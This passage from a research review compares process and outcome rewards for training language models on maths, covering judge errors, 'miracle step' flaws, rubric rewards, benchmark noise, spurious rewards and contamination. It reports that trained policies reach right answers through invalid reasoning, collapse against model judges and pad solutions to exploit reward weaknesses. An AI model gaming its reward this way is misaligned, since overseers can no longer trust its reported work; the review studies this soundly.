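The empirical evidence depends on the judge's reliability, which Wen and colleagues name as a key limitation. They note that repeated checks of the same solution sometimes gave conflicting verdicts. They report results under three rules, which accept a solution if it passes at least one, most or all of the checks, and they confirmed some verdicts on difficult problems by hand. Repetition removes random mistakes, but a flaw that the judge consistently misses will pass every check. Such flaws are a concern because the judge is a small model related to DeepSeek-R1, which approved many of its own wrong solutions to one olympiad problem in Feng and colleagues' tests.

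The judge's mistakes matter more when K is large. If it wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions, and a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 50 of 1,024 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the judge approves at least one of those 50 and the problem counts as solved by valid reasoning. A policy that produces more right answers has more chances to benefit from such mistakes. The results for small K and the proportion of right answers with valid reasoning are therefore more trustworthy than the results for K = 1,024.

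The experiment has no policy trained on process rewards, so even with a perfect judge it would show only that training on the answer check is better than no training.

### Miracle steps and rubric rewards

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, ran that comparison with a reward designed to catch right answers reached by invalid steps. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the answer check, and four annotators sorted the flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer into six types. The most common type, with 34 of 131 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 21 cases were "miracle steps", in which the solution jumps to a correct result that the earlier steps don't support.

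In one example, the model had to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation for every positive integer n. It tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checked it only for n = 1, and presented it as the only solution. A reward that checks only the final answer gives this solution full credit.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers, so they made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. In this situation, the theorem predicts little pressure towards valid reasoning. The researchers caution that the link with memorisation is only a correlation.

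As a remedy, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each training problem. A rubric might require a solution to verify the domain of a function or to justify a general rule instead of testing a few cases. Gemini also graded a set of solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce its grades. As in PAPO, each solution gets one grade, so the reward does not distinguish between its steps.

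This reward model detected flawed solutions better than the alternatives tested. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a language model given only a list of the flaw types and 0.38 for ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a public PRM. Still, 17.6% of the solutions to which it gave full marks were flawed.

Mang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for 200 updates on about 9,000 problems, once with the answer check and once with the rubric reward in its place. Gemini judged the reasoning in the resulting solutions. The results on AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, were:

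| Reward | Problems with a right answer (%) | Problems with a right answer and valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Rubric | 83.9 | 62.6 |

Much of the 35.9-point gain in the last column came from reaching right answers on more problems. But the reasoning also improved. Among problems with at least one right answer, the share with a valid solution rose from 46% to 75%. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

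The experiment is partly circular because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades for the reward model and judged the final solutions. The researchers compared Gemini's judgments with those of human experts, obtaining an F1 score of 0.90, and found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy's solutions. Circularity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the caution about 1,024 attempts also applies here.

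The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because the rubric-trained policy, unlike the one trained on the answer check, learned indirectly from a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the natural control, in which Gemini scores solutions without rubrics, would have been too expensive. They estimate that scoring steps directly takes about 200 Gemini calls per problem, whereas a rubric takes one.

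The run was also short, at 200 updates. Tan and colleagues' policy, trained on a judge's grades alone, improved for about 300 updates before its accuracy began to fall. The rubric-trained policy's run may have ended before it began to exploit a similar weakness in its reward model.

### Where the labels came from

The studies that examined reasoning rest on very different sources of information about which steps are valid:

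| Source of the process reward | Marker of the final solutions | Validity compared with training on the answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | people | about the same |
| Final answers, learned by an ORM | people | better or about the same, depending on the starting model |
| Calculations in written solutions | a validity measure on 45 problems | worse alone, better in a 0.9/0.1 mixture |
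| Exact traces from a story generator | a program with the same traces | better on abductive questions |
| Gemini's rubrics and grades | Gemini, checked by people | better |

None of these rewards comes from a PRM trained on completions, the most common kind in the training experiments. *Math-Shepherd*, the work on process advantage verifiers, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues all compared trained policies by their final answers. It is therefore still unknown whether step scores learned from completions make a policy's reasoning more valid.

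PROF comes closest to testing whether process rewards produce more valid steps. Ye and colleagues report that selecting training solutions with a public PRM improved the intermediate steps as well as the accuracy. But PROF uses the PRM only as a filter and keeps the answer check as its reward, so its results do not show what happens when a policy trains on the step scores themselves.

Either result is plausible. A PRM that learns completion-based labels well may give high scores to steps with errors that a validity measure should count. But Uesato and colleagues' ORM was also trained only on final answers, and it still learned to recognise correct steps on grade-school problems.

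A direct test would train one policy on the answer check alone and another on the answer check plus step scores from completions. People who did not know which policy wrote each solution would then judge whether its steps were valid. They should compare solutions to the same problems, because a policy that solves more hard problems has more opportunities to make mistakes in solutions with right answers.

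## How far the measured differences can be trusted

Most of the reported gaps between process and outcome rewards are a few points, and many come from experiments with only one training run per condition. Gaps that small can arise by chance or from how researchers tune and test their models.

### Errors from a limited set of test problems

A benchmark is a sample of the problems a model might face. If a model can solve a share p of all such problems, its accuracy on n of them has a standard error of

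$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between two models with similar accuracy and independent errors, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large. In percentage points, this gives:

| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy near | Error of one model | Error of a difference | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 83% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 (*Math-Shepherd*) |
| MATH | 5,000 | 32% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 (*Math-Shepherd*), 0.86 (Gao and colleagues) |
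| MATH-500 | 500 | 77% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 (CRM) |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 37% | 8.8 | 12.4 | 13.3 (CRM) |

None of these gaps reaches the roughly two standard errors that researchers usually want before ruling out chance. On a 30-problem AIME set, the standard error of a single model's score exceeds 6 points even at 15% accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a 36-problem evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded to 500 problems.

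The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because both models answered the same problems. Problems that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference, so the error depends almost entirely on d, the share of problems that exactly one model solves. It is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of problems. If the two models' successes were independent, d would be 28% at *Math-Shepherd*'s GSM8K scores, which gives the 1.5-point error in the table. Models trained from the same starting model probably disagree less. If d is 10%, the error falls to 0.9 points, and the 2.3-point gap is 2.6 times its error. *Math-Shepherd* reports only total scores in its own table, so readers can't calculate d from it.

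Several gaps in the same direction are also stronger evidence than one. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM beat its ORM in all four comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. If the four were independent, that average would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. But they come from two policies per arm, each tested on two benchmarks, so one lucky training run could have produced two of the gaps. Gao and colleagues tested six policies, and step scores raised sampled accuracy on MATH for all six, which would happen once in 64 times if each result were a coin toss.

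These calculations treat the trained policies as fixed. A longer test would reduce the errors in the table but would not show whether retraining the same model with the same reward would give the same result.

### Variation between training runs

Reinforcement learning uses random numbers to order the problems and sample the solutions. A different seed (the starting point for those numbers) produces a different policy, and later studies have measured how much these policies differ.

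*SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent five times with each of two reinforcement learning methods. The standard deviation of the average score across the five runs was 0.8 points for both methods. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three runs of each configuration, and reports standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion.

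Results vary more in other setups. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, but the largest were 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in programming. Some of that spread probably arose because the agents made different choices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that it tested. With only three runs, though, that estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

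If scores vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard error of 1.4 points from this variation alone. That is larger than Gao and colleagues' 0.86-point gain and nearly as large as *Math-Shepherd*'s 1.7-point gap on MATH.

Some newer experiments repeat their runs. Tan and colleagues ran PAPO with three seeds, and *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which tests a different way of assigning credit, also used three. Its method beat the strongest baseline on four mathematics benchmarks by more than either method's standard deviation.

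Repeated runs matter even more for detecting collapse, because a single stable run is weak evidence that a process reward is safe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs. At that rate, a single run has an even chance of avoiding collapse, and three runs have a one-in-eight chance of all avoiding it.

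### Evaluation settings

The same trained model can also get different scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine published models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. They then changed other settings:

- The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved accuracy by up to 15 points.
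- Running the same test on different computer clusters moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points.
- A change of testing software moved one model's AIME 2024 score by 4.5 points and left another's unchanged.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from randomly sampled answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from using a benchmark with only 30 problems, such as AIME 2024. It also doesn't measure variation between training runs, since every seed evaluates the same trained model.

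When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, many gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. Open-RS1's developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the retest it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for its starting model. Gains held up better when training started from a base model. One policy trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3% before training. They also tested the model that Cui and colleagues trained with PRIME, but without a matching outcome-only policy, so the retest does not show whether PRIME's step-level rewards helped.

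The measured differences also depend on the program that extracts the final answer. Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. If training with one reward happens to produce a policy whose answer format the program reads more reliably, that policy will appear to reason better.

These effects can be large. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, 71.8% in Cheng and colleagues' PURE experiments, and 49.4% in a third study, known for its results with meaningless rewards.

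### Random rewards that raise Qwen's scores

That study is *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; the lead author, Rulin Shao, is not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO for 300 updates with each of five rewards, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points. The last column recalculates them from Hochlehnert and colleagues' higher starting score.

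| What earned the reward | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| An answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind understated their models' scores before training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their post objected that a better test setup might raise the trained models' scores as well. Chandak and colleagues agreed that, ideally, someone would retest every model in the same way. Until then, the last column is only a rough guide. Still, rewarding the correct answer works best in either column.

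Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it, and those solutions were more accurate than the rest. Training with most of the rewards raised that share to around 90% or higher. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the effect without training, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

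It is harder to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit, since GRPO should then raise and lower each token's probability equally often. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a margin of 20%, the upper limit for a token at 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never cuts off its increases. For a token at 0.5, the limit applies at 0.6. Training therefore favours text to which the model already assigns a high probability.

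Other researchers dispute this account. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training several times. Accuracy sometimes fell with the limit in place and often rose without it, and the limit never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Shao and colleagues had also found that accuracy could rise or fall by chance in runs without the limit. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues report that random rewards raised or lowered accuracy under PPO and GRPO but left it flat under RLOO. The choice of algorithm may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

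The effect also appears outside Qwen, though less reliably. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards brought no gain to Llama or OLMo models. Chen, Li and colleagues saw a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improve from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates. But that starting score is suspiciously low, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for a much smaller model of the same type with a longer limit on its answers. The Llama model may therefore have improved partly by learning to finish its answers within the limit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and attributes such effects to how well a model can already do the task.

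### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation for Qwen's gains, which is that the model had seen the test. They showed models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
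| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the older benchmarks were in Qwen's training data.

To test whether memory explains the effect of meaningless rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five and ten steps. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. However, long arithmetic differs from MATH in other ways besides being new to the model. The accurate reward also gave partial credit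 for near misses, while the random one was decided by a coin toss. The experiment therefore shows that meaningless rewards don't help on every task, but it doesn't show that memory is the only reason they help on MATH.

Chen, Li and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also be contaminated, gained less, while their Llama model did gain. But they also note that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so its gain is poor evidence against contamination.

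Benchmarks can mislead even when their test problems haven't leaked into the training data. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that training on a benchmark's training problems gives nearly the same score as training on its test problems. They conclude that such benchmarks cannot reliably measure further progress.

### Comparisons in which both arms share the bias

Most of the experiments on process rewards since late 2024 trained Qwen models and tested them on MATH, AMC or AIME. An improvement over the untrained model's score in these experiments shows little about the reward, because rewards assigned at random might have produced much of it. A difference between two models trained with different rewards is better evidence. Both start with the same memorized material and response patterns, and the same program grades their answers, so a bias that raises both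 scores equally cancels out.

Memorised problems can also make a real difference look smaller. If both policies recall 40% of the test problems, a 5-point lead on the rest appears as a 3-point lead overall. Benchmarks that Qwen could not recite are therefore more useful. One is Minerva Math, where PURE's combined reward beat the answer check by 5.2, 0.3 and 3.7 points for its three models. The average lead is 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the errors are independent. This agrees with PURE's overall result but would not establish it alone.

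The effect of a model's existing habits does not cancel out of a comparison if one reward brings them out faster than the other. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, most rewards produced large gains within 50 updates, before the policy could have learned much mathematics. This problem is therefore more likely to affect claims about speed on Qwen models, including PURE's threefold reduction in training steps and PRIME's gain in sample efficiency, than claims about final accuracy. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models, and Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath and DeepSeekMath, so their results do not depend on Qwen's habits.

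A deliberately uninformative reward can test for this problem, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including one. Tan and colleagues used random grades as this test for PAPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded the answer's format alone as a control. Even when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on a single problem, rewarding the correct answer gave 7.4 points more on MATH-500 than rewarding format alone.

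The collapses are the most trustworthy results. Memorisation does not explain them, because it would raise scores, and the answer-check arms trained from the same models did not fail in the same way. The padded solutions also show directly how the policies earned their rewards.

### Unequal tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Tuning one method more than the other can bias a comparison even when both start from the same model. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A team that tries eight settings and reports the best will, on average, report a score 1.4 points above the method's true mean, or 1.9 points above it with 20 settings. If the team runs the baseline once, at default settings, this selection alone creates a gap as large as many in the literature, and real differences between settings widen it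 further.

Few of the experiments rule out the possibility that a poorly tuned baseline explains part of the measured difference. Kazemnejad and colleagues did the most to address this, by tuning PPO and reusing its settings for VinePPO. Singh and colleagues' result from doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO shows how much baseline tuning can matter.

Choosing which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) to report has a similar effect. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, checkpoints selected using separate proxy tests in one agent's runs scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the final checkpoints, depending on the subject. Comparing one arm's best checkpoint with the other's last could therefore produce a gap the size of *Math-Shepherd*'s even if both arms used the same reward.

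Using the best checkpoint for both arms is fairer than using it for only one, but it still favours the more erratic policy, as it did in PURE's process-only runs. The choice of checkpoint can also change the size of a result, even when both arms follow the same rule. PAPO's lead on OlympiadBench was 5.0 points when each arm was measured at its best checkpoint and 8.3 points at the end of training.

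### A decisive experiment

An experiment that settled whether step scores add anything to an answer check would have to separate their placement from the other things a PRM brings. Five arms could do this. All would use the answer check, and four of them would use it in runs of equal length:

| Arm | Addition to the answer check | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | baseline for the same number of updates |
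| Plain, more compute | larger groups of solutions | baseline for the same total compute |
| Step scores | each step's own progress, from a PRM | the method under test |
| Averaged scores | the solution's average progress, given to every step | shows the value of the PRM without step-level credit |
| Shuffled scores | the same progress scores, assigned to random steps | shows the effect of larger and noisier updates |

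If a PRM gives three steps progress scores of +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1, the averaged arm gives each step about −0.07, and the shuffled arm might give −0.5, +0.1 and +0.2. The total is −0.2 in all three arms, so if the step-score arm beat the other two, its advantage would have to come from crediting the right steps. The PRM should start from the same model as the policy and learn from that model's own completions. Otherwise the policy might gain by learning from a stronger model.

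The number of runs depends on how much they vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs:

| Standard deviation between runs | Difference to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 6 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 17 |
| 4.4 points | 2 points | 77 |

Six runs for each of five arms in three model families would make 90 runs. If the standard deviation is one point, that would be enough to detect a two-point gain in one family or a one-point average gain across all three. Qwen, Llama and OLMo would be a sensible choice. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could search them for the test problems. Each family would need training problems that its model sometimes solves.

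Experimenters should try the same number of settings in each arm, including learning rates, choose the best for each arm on validation problems, and then train again with new seeds. The compute budget should include these trials, the completions used to produce the PRM's labels, and the PRM's training and scoring. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the main reasons to doubt reported gains. Runs should last at least 1,000 updates, since policies in earlier experiments collapsed after 270, 365 and 700. Researchers should report results for both the final checkpoint and the one that scores best on the validation problems.

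Researchers could test the policies on problems written or generated after the models' release, using Wu and colleagues' method to check that no model can complete the problems from a fragment. If two policies get different results on 15% of the problems, about 1,500 problems would bring the standard error of the difference between them down to one percentage point.

Human raters should also mark the steps in each arm's solutions to problems that every arm solved, without knowing which policy wrote them. Detecting a fall in the share of flawed solutions from 10% to 5% would take about 430 marked solutions per arm, roughly twice as many as Uesato and colleagues' raters marked for each model.
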